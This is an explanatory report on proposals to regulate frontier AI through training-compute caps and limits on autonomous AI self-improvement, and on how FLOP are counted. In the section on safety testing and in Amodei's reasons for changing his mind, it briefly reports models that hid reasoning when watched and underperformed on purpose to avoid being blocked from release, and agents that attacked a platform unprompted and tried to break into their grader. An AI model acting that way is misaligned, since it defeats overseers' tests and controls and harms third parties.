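# Bans on large training runs and limits on autonomous code writing as ways to regulate frontier AI

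## What is being limited and why

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, such as OpenAI's GPT series, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Since 2023 researchers, campaigners and politicians, and more recently some AI companies, have called for rules that would slow or stop the development of more capable models. Two kinds of rule recur in these proposals. A compute cap would forbid any training run that uses more than a set amount of computation. An autonomy limit would restrict how far, or how soon, AI systems may develop new AI without human involvement. Both apply to the development of new, more capable models. As Rodriguez (2026) explains in an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, if a government stopped companies tomorrow from building anything more powerful, the public could go on using today's chatbots.

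### How a frontier model is made

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that a computer combines with an input text to predict what comes next. In pretraining, the model predicts each next fragment in trillions of words of text and code, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the predictions. After weeks or months, the model can continue almost any text but follows instructions poorly. The developer then shapes it further through post-training, first with examples of good answers and then with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and an algorithm strengthens whatever led to high scores. Reinforcement learning works well for programming because a computer can often score code by running it.

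Inference means running the finished model. The parameters no longer change, but every answer requires computation, and a model that reasons at length before answering uses more of it.

Computation is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplications. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), a legal article on how regulators sort AI models, lists it as one measure alongside benchmark scores, revenue and number of users.

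Large training runs need thousands of chips to finish in a practical amount of time. European law attaches extra duties to a model when its training compute reaches 10^25 FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip that went on sale in 2022, performs about 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training, so a single H100 would need more than 300 years to reach that amount. Ten thousand of them would need under twelve days at full speed, or about a month at 40 per cent of full speed, which is closer to what large runs achieve. The chips must also exchange results after every training step, and slow connections leave expensive hardware idle. Developers therefore put thousands of chips in one building, or in a few buildings with very fast links.

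Much of the appeal of a compute cap is that computing hardware is easier to regulate than data or ideas. Anyone can copy a dataset, and employees who leave a company can take research ideas with them, but a large cluster of specialised chips is expensive, needs a great deal of electricity and is hard to hide. Inference is easier to spread out, since each copy of a model needs far fewer chips than the training run did.

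### Coding agents and recursive self-improvement

Limits on autonomous code writing concern work that people at AI companies have so far done themselves. A coding agent is a language model that can read and change files and run programs on a computer. If customers of a web shop cannot pay with a second card, for example, the agent finds the relevant code, drafts a change, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again until the tests pass. A person may review the result before it goes live. Code writing is autonomous when people give little or no direction or review.

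An AI company can use the same agent on its own code, with nearly the same steps. It might ask the agent to speed up the program that feeds text to the chips, or to try a new training method on a small model and report whether it helped. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* points out that companies did not build coding agents only for this purpose. General gains in programming skill still carry over to AI research. Sometimes the purpose is explicit. Google DeepMind built an agent, AlphaEvolve, to improve algorithms, including some that help train the models it runs on.

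Most proposals therefore target only the use of frontier models for work that makes later frontier models more capable. A law against code writing in general would also cover the web shop and much of the software industry, with little gain in safety. The targeted work is not always easy to separate from ordinary programming, since a faster compiler written for ordinary customers may also speed up a training run.

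Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, traces the fear behind these proposals to the mathematician Irving John Good, who in 1965 imagined a machine that could outdo any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. In recursive self-improvement, as this is now called, AI systems build more capable successors, which then build their own. It is "full" when no human takes part.

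Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a partial form of this has begun across the industry, but he does not claim that the full form exists. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that he said in November that models cannot yet build their successors without human intervention and understanding, but might soon. According to Rodriguez, a machine would also have to take over research work besides writing code, including deciding what to try, working out what succeeded and choosing what comes next.

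Tom Davidson of Forethought Research, whom Transformer interviewed, thinks perhaps a few dozen top researchers drive the biggest advances today. A company whose models matched them could run thousands or millions of copies. Little is known about how much this would speed up development. Estimates range from twofold to twentyfold, and Davidson has suggested that capabilities could increase a thousandfold within a year.

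Some evidence now comes from inside a company. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models had made about two years' worth of progress in one year, by the standard of earlier years, and attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI assistance. Salvaggio, who reports the estimate, is sceptical of the whole idea and notes that Anthropic commissioned the study and redacted the evidence METR found most useful. Even if the estimate is right, people were still in charge of the work, so it doesn't show whether the gains would compound once they were not.

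### Acting before the danger is measurable

The case for both kinds of rule starts from the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that people can seldom foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) applies the dilemma to AI. If dangerous abilities can arrive before anyone knows how to measure them, a law that takes effect only after harm has occurred may come too late.

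One answer is to regulate capability by testing each model and stopping the developer if the model can do something dangerous. In June 2026 Amodei proposed a version of this, modelled on aircraft certification, under which a frontier model that failed safety tests could not stay on the market. Rodriguez sees an appeal in such checkpoints because they delay a developer only for as long as it takes to fix the problem, and a developer that can show its model is safe loses almost no time.

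She objects that the tests are not good enough to be relied on in this way. Safety testers found that OpenAI's model Astra could tell around half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading. Researchers have caught other models doing badly on purpose when a high score would have prevented their release. Checkpoints also tend to come late. By the time a model fails one, it already exists and hackers could steal it. Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of policy for the Asia-Pacific region, says in Rediff's *Why Anthropic Wants A 'Speed Limit' On AI's Self-Improvement* (2026) that the models companies keep for internal use can be weeks or even a couple of months ahead of what the public knows about, and may be the most dangerous ones.

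A compute cap limits computing power, which has been one of the main sources of more capable models, so nobody has to test or agree on what a particular model can do. An autonomy limit restricts the development process itself, on the premise that the greatest danger comes from the speed of automated development and from people losing track of how their systems came to be the way they are.

Limits on training compute and on autonomous code writing both restrict a proxy for what people actually fear, and each proxy has a weakness. Rodriguez compares a compute cap to a limit on fuel, which works until engineers build a more efficient engine. Algorithmic efficiency, the capability that a given amount of training compute produces, keeps rising as methods improve, so a fixed cap allows more capable models over time. Autonomy has no natural unit. Compute can be counted in FLOPs in any data centre,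 but two honest managers could disagree about how much of a research project the machine did.

There is also a respectable case for waiting. Amodei himself made it about 2023 and 2024, when nobody knew what form the risks would take and early laws might have added paperwork while missing the real hazards. He also thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones, so the extra time would have been wasted.

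He gives two reasons for changing his mind. The pace had picked up since the summer of 2026, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without being asked to, and had tried to break into the software that was grading them. The attack happened during an evaluation inside the developer's own operation, so a rule that checks models at the point of sale would have missed it. Someone who favours waiting can reply that no one was hurt, the damage was small and the warning arrived in good time. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a similar, more capable swarm could take over much of the internet, but that is a forecast, and he offers no measurement to support the date. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, goes further, concluding that governments should not wait for another warning. Much of the disagreement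 is about whether the next attack would do as little damage as this one.

### Bans, threshold duties and waiting periods

In public debate, people often conflate rules that differ considerably in law. A ban makes an activity illegal. For example, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill before the US Congress, would permanently prohibit anyone from developing or distributing systems that outperform people across most intellectual tasks, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

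A threshold duty leaves the activity legal but adds obligations above a line. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP of training compute to identify models that may pose systemic risk, according to the Takshashila Institution's *State of AI Governance 2025* (2026). The developer of such a model takes on additional safety duties but may still train it. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo (2024) defends thresholds as a filter that triggers further scrutiny, because training compute is an imprecise guide to how harmful a model may be. Choosing the right number matters far more for a cap, because a badly set cap forbids some harmless models outright, whereas a badly set reporting threshold subjects them to paperwork and lets some risky models escape a check.

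A waiting period delays a particular use of a model. Anthropic has committed to waiting 14 days after finishing a frontier model before using it to improve later ones, and Amodei has suggested 60 to 90 days for the industry.

A rule's legal form, such as a ban or a duty, does not determine what it limits. A compute cap bans an input above a certain size, while the superintelligence bill bans a capability. A duty can also apply to a process. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a reworked version of the FRONTIER Act, another bill in Congress, would require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement without forbidding it.

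### What is in force

As of early December 2026, no country or state appears to have a compute cap or an autonomy limit in force. This finding rests mainly on surveys of American and European rules, so it is less certain for the rest of the world. The EU imposes duties on models above a compute threshold. The United States required disclosure for models above 10^26 FLOP until the government revoked the executive order behind the requirement. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier AI, but the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes them as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

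Many proposals are before Congress, but none has become law. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists bills and plans ranging from incident reporting to a ban on models capable of recursive self-improvement. Some of these have better prospects because Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. However, Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects a cool response from the White House.

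Companies chose the limits they follow today and can drop them whenever they like. Besides its 14-day wait, Anthropic has put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks in the summer to tighten security. Amodei does not want such delays to become a halt, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

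The closest thing to a legal prohibition is an ordinance in Bloomington, Indiana, where the city council voted on 4 November to ban superintelligence. The ordinance covers distributing such a system to people and businesses in the city or deploying it there. Its operative sentence, quoted in RedState's *Bloomington Drew a Line for Superintelligent AI. Now Try Enforcing It* (2026), does not mention training. Five days after the vote, the mayor had not yet signed the ordinance. Dave Rollo, the councilmember who wrote it, told Indiana Public Media in *Mocked city council ‘superintelligence’ ban aims to spur action elsewhere* (2026) that the city cannot currently enforce the ban because experts disagree about what would count as superintelligence. He hopes hundreds of cities will copy it and force legislators at higher levels of government to act. Fred Cate, a law professor at Indiana University,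 compared the ban to an ordinance against drugs that are "too strong" when nobody can know which drugs those are.

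## Proposals to ban training runs above a set size

A limit set in FLOP avoids the difficulty that Cate saw in Bloomington's ordinance, because a developer can estimate training compute in advance and know whether a planned run would be legal. Proposals since 2023 have set the limit anywhere from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold range, and they also differ on what should happen to models that already exist.

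### The proposals of 2023

The first prominent call for a limit was *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Signed by more than a thousand business leaders and researchers, the letter asked AI companies to pause "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, but gave no numerical threshold. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. Senator Bernie Sanders quotes the letter's central demand in the findings of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a bill to halt the construction of data centres.

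"More powerful" than GPT-4 might refer to training compute, test scores or something else. Even a limit based on compute was hard to apply, because OpenAI has not published how much it used to train GPT-4. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computation behind AI models, estimates the figure at about 2×10^25 FLOP. A rival that wanted to comply would have had to guess the limit, and no leading company paused.

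By October, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) had suggested a specific limit for a ban in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, which proposed a single international institution with a monopoly on advanced AI development. National authorities would monitor and audit training runs above a "Frontier Threshold", for which the paper gives no figure. Above a higher "Horizon Threshold", set at 10^24 FLOP, they would prohibit runs by default unless the consortium itself was doing the training. The paper's only reason for choosing 10^24 is the amount of compute that frontier models then used, although Epoch estimates that OpenAI had already used about twenty times as much for GPT-4.

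Member states would require cloud companies to block training runs above a set size, and would lower that limit as training methods improved. Work on narrow systems, such as those for medical imaging or fraud detection, could continue. The consortium would still develop large models, starting at about GPT-4's level and building more capable systems only after showing that the earlier ones were safe. Hausenloy and colleagues did not address whether governments would agree to this.

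Later that year, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) turned the idea into treaty text. Its "Moratorium Threshold" is also 10^24. States would have to prohibit the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of AI systems above it, for both civilian and military purposes. This goes much further than a ban on new training. GPT-4 had already been on sale for months, and if Epoch's estimate is about right, the treaty would have made it illegal to use GPT-4 or even to keep a copy.

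Miotti's lower threshold, the "Danger Threshold", is 10^21 FLOP. Developers whose training runs fall between the two thresholds would have to show that they followed safeguards such as information security, risk assessments and outside audits. A single H100 running at 40 per cent of full speed would reach 10^21 FLOP in about a month, so these duties would apply to small firms and individual researchers as well as large companies. The treaty would also ban human-level AI and superintelligence, however much compute they needed.

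States would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the moratorium threshold, until a new international agency took over adjusting it. Miotti expected both thresholds to fall over time. The agency could lift the moratorium if it found compelling evidence that it could safely build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence.

### Aguirre's limits on size and speed

Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, called for a much higher cap in 2025. *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, proposes that every jurisdiction that hosts AI systems set a hard limit of 10^27 FLOP on the total compute that goes into any model's output. An agreement between at least the United States and China would back these national laws. He says that 10^27 is more than anyone had yet used to train a model and that the limit could be raised or lowered. Epoch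 estimates that xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, took 4.6×10^26 FLOP to train, almost half of the cap.

Aguirre's second cap would limit a running AI system to 10^20 FLOP per second, because a cap on training does not stop a developer from running a legal model on a vast number of chips. He roughly equates 10^18 FLOP per second with 1,000 H100s, so the limit is about 100,000 H100s working on one system. He describes such a system as a set of connected neural networks and other software, so presumably separate customers' conversations would count separately, while a group of cooperating agents would count as one system.

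Companies would have to report the compute of any model above 10^25 FLOP, or above 10^18 FLOP per second. Training and use below the caps would stay legal but would be subject to other rules. Aguirre calls a compute limit a blunt tool and says it would be unlikely to prevent general AI powerful enough to disrupt society unless it were quite low. He wants the caps mainly as a backstop against runaway progress to superintelligence. For less extreme systems, he relies on licensing and on strict legal liability for developers whose systems combine high capability, generality and autonomy.

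### MIRI's draft agreement

The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) released on 18 November 2025. MIRI is a non-profit that has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. The paper contains treaty text with a commentary on each article. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers knew how to build it safely.

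Under this draft, each country would forbid any training run above 10^24 FLOP, while runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no permission. A developer planning a run between those limits would first have to give the coalition's technical body its training code, supervised access to its data and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the training site would then have to approve the run in writing, after checking that it used only techniques from an approved list. During training, the technical body could ask for copies of the model and pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities.

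The approval step gives two rival governments a veto over every medium-sized training run in the member countries, including commercial ones. The commentary on the treaty describes the middle band as "reporting but not approval", which contradicts the treaty text. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* confirms that developers would need approval in advance. *AI Training*, a parallel text on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a softer procedure. A run counts as approved if the international agency does not respond within 30 days, though the agency can give itself more time and developers' governments can appeal against excessive delays.

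Post-training has a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP. Under the draft, any further training of a model that predates the agreement counts as post-training, so the limit also applies if a company continues pretraining an old model. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. The developers of many of these have published the parameters, so anyone can download and run them. Scher and colleagues accept that governments cannot prevent people from doing so, but think governments can prevent large modifications.

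MIRI puts the training compute of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 at 3×10^24 FLOP and that of DeepSeek-R1 at about 4×10^24. DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further to reason at length before answering. Both figures are rounded, but the gap suggests that this extra training used several times the compute that the ceiling would allow.

People could keep using models of any size that predate the agreement. The technical body could also exempt safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director-general considered safe. An exempt run might exceed 10^24 under supervision. These exemptions weaken the clear limit that makes a compute cap attractive, since a large model trained for medicine may also be good at many other things. The parallel text guards against this with a two-thirds vote of the coalition's governing council, whereas the main draft gives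 each council member a veto.

The director-general could change the FLOP thresholds immediately if delay posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. The council would begin with two members, the United States and China, and would act only by consensus. Scher and colleagues value the consensus requirement because it protects the limits from short-term pressure to relax them, but it also makes the limits hard to tighten. If better training methods made 10^24 FLOP dangerous and one of the two governments opposed a lower threshold, the director-general's change would lapse after 30 days.

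### Where the numbers come from

The authors say their thresholds are guesses that need further study. They would prefer to limit what models can do, but they limit training compute instead because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

No available forecast could establish the right limit on training compute. AI companies use "scaling laws", formulas fitted to small experiments, to predict how much better a larger model will be at guessing the next piece of text. No one knows how to reliably turn that prediction into a forecast of real abilities, such as whether the model could carry out AI research. The formulas also assume that training methods and data stay the same, while both are improving quickly. MIRI concludes that nobody knows how many FLOP it would take to train superintelligence, and that this uncertainty favours a low limit because the dangerous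 level could be close.

This argument supports caution but not a particular threshold, since uncertainty is as good a reason for 10^23 FLOP as for 10^24. Scher and colleagues base their figures partly on experience with existing models. They judge that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and the methods of mid-2025 would not be dangerous, and that models trained with 10^22 have so far been harmless. They also allow for delay, because they expect an agreement to take effect one or two years after publication. They cite a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year. By the time the agreement took effect, a run of 10^24 FLOP could therefore match one that needed three to nine times as much compute when they wrote, so they set the cap lower than they would for immediate use.

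The compute thresholds also have to fit the draft's limit on hardware, which would require anyone with more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, to keep them in a monitored facility. In 2025 a set of 16 cost about $500,000, so few individuals would exceed the limit by accident. Someone running 16 H100s outside a monitored facility, at half of their maximum speed in a low-precision format, could pass the reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would take two years to reach the ban at 10^24. MIRI concedes that governments probably could not reliably monitor clusters that small. Inspectors would find it much easier to notice 100,000 chips on a run of 10^26 than 1,000 chips on a run of 10^24. MIRI recognised this as a reason for a higher cap but gave it little weight.

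MIRI acknowledges the risk that its thresholds are wrong. Governments that adopted the agreement would be assuming that nobody could train superintelligence with 10^24 FLOP and the methods available when the agreement began, or with 10^22 FLOP and methods that researchers had secretly developed since. The first assumption looks fairly safe for the methods of 2025, because xAI used hundreds of times more compute for its largest models that year without producing superintelligence. The second depends on how far secret research could get. At the average rate of improvement, it would take a little over four years before 10^22 FLOP could achieve what 10^24 FLOP could at the start, but a single large discovery could shorten that.

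Scher and colleagues cite arms control as a precedent. In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships, and the START treaty of 1991 required the two nuclear powers to phase out more than 4,000 warheads each. States have therefore accepted numerical limits before, including limits below what they already had. The comparison is weaker on measurement, because a kiloton measures a bomb's destructive force directly, whereas a FLOP measures the computation used to train a model. Even with a direct measure, the test ban did not enter into force until 1990, after the two governments had agreed on how to verify each other's tests.

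### Caps beside reporting thresholds and existing models

Three laws and one bill set compute thresholds ten to a hundred times higher than MIRI's cap, and all four still allow developers to train models above them. The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP. A developer that crosses it must notify the European Commission but may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may also apply the same rules to smaller models. California's SB 53, from 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, both apply to models above 10^26 FLOP. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, uses the same threshold. It would bar companies from deploying a model above that threshold unless they took part in a Department of Energy testing programme.

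The table compares these numbers and the proposed caps with estimates for well-known models. OpenAI published the GPT-3 figure, MIRI uses the DeepSeek and gpt-oss figures, and the rest are Epoch's estimates.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Rule or model | Date | What the rule does, or who made the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | Miotti's Danger Threshold | 2023 | Safeguards become compulsory |
| 10^22 | MIRI draft, lower line | November 2025 | Developers must report and get approval |
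| 10^23 | MIRI draft, post-training cap | November 2025 | Ban on larger post-training runs |
| 3×10^23 | GPT-3 | 2020 | OpenAI |
| 10^24 | Caps of Hausenloy and colleagues, Miotti and the MIRI draft | 2023 and 2025 | Ban |
| 3×10^24 | DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | DeepSeek |
| 4×10^24 | DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | DeepSeek |
| 5×10^24 | gpt-oss-120B | August 2025 | OpenAI |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | In force since 2024 | Extra safety duties |
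| 10^25 | Aguirre's lower line | 2025 | Developers must report compute |
| 2×10^25 | GPT-4 | March 2023 | OpenAI |
| 10^26 | SB 53, RAISE Act, Hawley-Blumenthal bill | 2025 | Transparency duties or, in the bill, testing |
| 4.6×10^26 | Grok 3 | February 2025 | xAI |
| 5×10^26 | Grok 4 | July 2025 | xAI |
| 10^27 | Aguirre's cap | 2025 | Ban |

The largest estimate dates from July 2025, so the record may now be higher. Companies rarely publish these figures, and outsiders' estimates can be quite inaccurate.

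Turning a reporting threshold that legislators have already accepted, such as 10^26 operations, into a ban would change both its purpose and the direction in which it needs to move over time. Legislators set a reporting threshold to identify the few leading developers. As training runs grow, more companies exceed it, and a regulator that wants reports only from the leaders will want to raise it. A cap is meant to hold back capability, so regulators have to lower it as training methods improve.

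A fixed compute threshold permits more capable models as training becomes more efficient. President Biden's executive order brought the threshold of 10^26 operations into US policy in October 2023, when no known model had reached it. If the compute needed for a given capability has fallen threefold a year since then, a run of 10^26 operations today produces a model as capable as one that would have taken about 3×10^27 at the time. That is tolerable for a reporting rule, which still covers the largest developers, but a ban fixed at 10^26 would have become about thirty times looser.

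A ban would also give companies near the threshold more reason to dispute how compute is counted. A developer slightly above a reporting threshold loses little by filing a report, but under a ban it would lose the whole model. It would plan its runs to finish just below the limit and contest every doubtful operation, so the rules for counting FLOP would matter far more. The EU's flexible approach, with exceptions in both directions, suits a filter better than a prohibition because companies would gain a great deal from any exception to a ban.

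Some proposals stop short of an automatic ban. The treaty outlined in *New AI safety treaty paper out* uses a compute threshold to trigger rigorous oversight and audits by an international network of AI safety institutes, which could pause a project if they found its risks unacceptable. An error in the threshold does less damage under this design, because a person reviews each model before a project is paused. The drawback is that it relies on the tests and judgements that a compute cap was supposed to make unnecessary.

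### Safety margin or overreach

MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP is far below the compute used to train the largest existing models. Epoch estimates that Grok 4 used about 500 times as much. If training efficiency improved threefold each year, it would take between five and six years before a run at the cap could match Grok 4. MIRI wrote in November 2025 that the frontier models of the time were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense. A critic could therefore fairly say that MIRI wants to forbid a wide range of training that it does not believe to be dangerous.

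The comparison with Grok 4 exaggerates the margin because xAI's models were unusually large. Scher and colleagues describe DeepSeek-V3 as near the state of the art in August 2025, and DeepSeek trained it with only three times the compute the cap would allow. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took five times the cap. Measured against developers who use compute well, the margin is between twelve and eighteen months of average progress. The team expects governments to need about that long to bring an agreement into force. By then, a new model within the cap could plausibly match DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120B, and sooner if progress has sped up, as the team believes. The cap therefore does not look extremely low as a limit on capability. The team does not expect it to hold for decades on its own, so the draft also restricts research into better training methods.

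The stronger objection is that the cap would bind many developers. MIRI estimates that a training run of 10^24 FLOP costs around a million dollars, which a great many companies and some universities can afford. Few organisations could afford a run of 10^26 FLOP, which would cost about a hundred million dollars at the same price per operation. Dozens of models had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and every one of their developers would need monitoring.

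Users would lose less than developers, because existing models would stay available. A hospital or a software firm could keep using the best existing model and adapt it with up to 10^23 FLOP of further training, but would go without the better models that companies would otherwise have built. MIRI accepts that a cap set too low would waste a huge amount of value. It thinks a cap set too high would be worse, because governments could raise a low cap later but might be unable to contain a dangerous model.

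The reasonable margin also depends on the cap's purpose. Aguirre's cap is a thousand times higher than MIRI's, mainly because he wants it to stop a sudden leap to superintelligence and leaves most other dangers to liability and licensing. MIRI has no confidence that regulators could recognise a safe superintelligence if a company applied for a licence to build one, so it relies much more on its cap. Someone worried about jobs might want a still lower cap, since, as MIRI points out, even slight improvements on current models could matter to them. MIRI's own concern is to prevent superintelligence and other unacceptably dangerous systems, and it sets its cap below the frontier only because it does not know how far beyond the frontier those systems lie.

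Events since publication have cast more doubt on another part of the draft, which leaves existing models in use. Scher and colleagues allowed this partly because, as of August 2025, the models did not seem capable enough to bring superintelligence much closer just by running. They warned that once a model could automate much of AI development, governments would have to control inference as well as training, using more intrusive measures. METR's estimate of how much AI assistance has sped up progress at Anthropic suggests that this point is closer than it was, even if the estimate is too high. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues still judged the agreement technically sufficient, if governments implemented it at once, in the version published in conference proceedings in July 2026, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. That judgment is harder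 to accept if the models the agreement leaves in use can already do much of the work of finding better training methods.

### Freezing data centres instead

A government could also limit training indirectly, by restricting the data centers where it takes place. Sanders introduced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act in March 2026. His office's announcement, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, presents the bill as a reasonable pause in AI development to keep humanity safe. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on 24 June with nine cosponsors, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

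The Senate bill would stop all construction and upgrading of AI data centres in the United States, including work already under way, rather than set a limit in FLOP. A site would count as an AI data centre if its owner used it to develop or operate AI models "at scale", which the bill does not define. A site would also count if it could draw more than 20 megawatts and had either very high power per server rack or liquid cooling. This second test does not mention AI, so it could cover a large scientific supercomputer.

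The moratorium would last until Congress passed further laws, one of which would have to end it expressly. Together, the laws would have to provide for federal approval of AI products before release, ensure that workers shared in the economic gains, protect households from higher electricity bills, protect the climate, and let affected communities reject a data centre. Until other countries adopted comparable rules, the Secretary of Commerce would have to block exports of computing hardware to them for AI data centres or large-scale AI work. Existing data centres could keep running.

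The moratorium would limit training only loosely and unpredictably, because it would hold down the total supply of computing power in the United States without limiting how much of it a company put into one model. An H100 chip, with its share of the server and cooling, draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so a 20-megawatt site could house about 14,000 of them. At 40 per cent of full speed, they would reach MIRI's cap in about two days. Companies already operate clusters of more than 100,000 such chips, and a cluster of that size could reach Aguirre's 10^27 in under ten months. A developer could also move chips from serving customers to training. The moratorium would slow the growth of the largest runs over several years but would do little to limit the next large run.

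Unlike a training cap, the bill would also stop new capacity for answering customers' questions, so the price of using existing models might rise. For someone who cares mainly about frontier training, the bill is therefore too broad as well as too weak. Its breadth is less of an objection for its sponsors, whose concerns include electricity prices, surveillance and jobs as well as dangerous AI.

In March 2026, the Associated Press described the bill as unlikely to advance in either chamber (*Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, PBS). If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

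## Counting the computation in a training run

A cap set in FLOP needs a counting method that gives a developer and a regulator roughly the same answer for the same run. They can calculate the total from the model and its training data, or from the chips and how long they ran. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission reads the AI Act, accept both methods. The Commission published them in July 2025 and enacted them in November, according to BioDiritto's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for providers* (2025), an entry on an Italian legal website. The Commission wrote these non-binding guidelines for thresholds that trigger duties, but they settle many questions that a ban would also raise.

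### Counting from the model

Most of the work in training a language model is matrix multiplication. Multiplying a table of m rows and k columns by one of k rows and n columns takes m × k × n multiplications and about as many additions, or roughly 2 × m × k × n operations. In a standard language model this comes to about two operations per parameter for each token, the fragment of text that the model reads or predicts. Those two operations produce the prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, because the training program has to calculate how the error depends on every parameter and on every intermediate result. This gives the usual formula:

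training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the result is 6 × (7×10^10) × (1.5×10^13), or 6.3×10^24 FLOP. That is about six times MIRI's cap of 10^24 and two-thirds of the EU's threshold of 10^25.

Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only some of their parameters. For these models, the formula should count only the parameters used for each token. According to its technical report, DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting the active parameters gives 3.3×10^24 FLOP, in line with MIRI's figure. Counting all of them gives 6×10^25 FLOP, eighteen times as much, which would put the model well above the EU's threshold.

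The formula also leaves out the work of comparing each token with the others in the same passage, which is small when passages are short. The European Commission considers the formula safe if the number of parameters is well above one-twelfth of the number of tokens in the input, a condition that any large language model meets. The 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues, which the Commission cites, has a stricter condition based on the model's width, the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. A model with 70 billion parameters might have a width of about 8,000. The omitted work would then add roughly 8 per cent to the count with passages of 8,000 tokens, and would about double the count with passages of 100,000 tokens. Developers usually use such long passages only in a short final stage, so the error over a whole run is normally modest.

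### Counting from the chips

The other method multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and their utilisation, which is the share of peak speed they achieved. Suppose a developer trains the same 70-billion-parameter model on 4,096 H100s for 45 days, or 3.89 million seconds. Each chip can perform 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. At 40 per cent utilisation, the total is again 6.3×10^24 FLOP.

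The two counts agree because the example assumes the right utilisation. At 30 per cent, the count from the chips would be 4.7×10^24 FLOP, and at 50 per cent 7.9×10^24, so an outsider who knew the number of chips and the dates but had to guess the utilisation could easily be wrong by a quarter. DeepSeek reported using 2.79 million chip-hours for V3, on a version of the H100 with the same peak speed. At 40 per cent utilisation, that gives 4×10^24 FLOP, about a fifth more than the count from the model. But DeepSeek did much of the training in an 8-bit format, in which these chips are twice as fast. An inspector who applied the 40 per cent to the 8-bit peak would get 7.9×10^24, more than double the count from the model.

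Chips also perform operations that the formula doesn't count. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and recalculate them when needed. Doing this throughout a run raises the total from about six operations per parameter per token to about eight, so counting every operation would give 8.4×10^24 for the 70-billion-parameter model. The Commission leaves out this recomputation, and so does the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, a set of counting principles from an association of large AI companies. The Forum reasons that the extra operations save memory without making the model more capable. Crashes also add operations, because the chips have to repeat the work done since the last saved copy.

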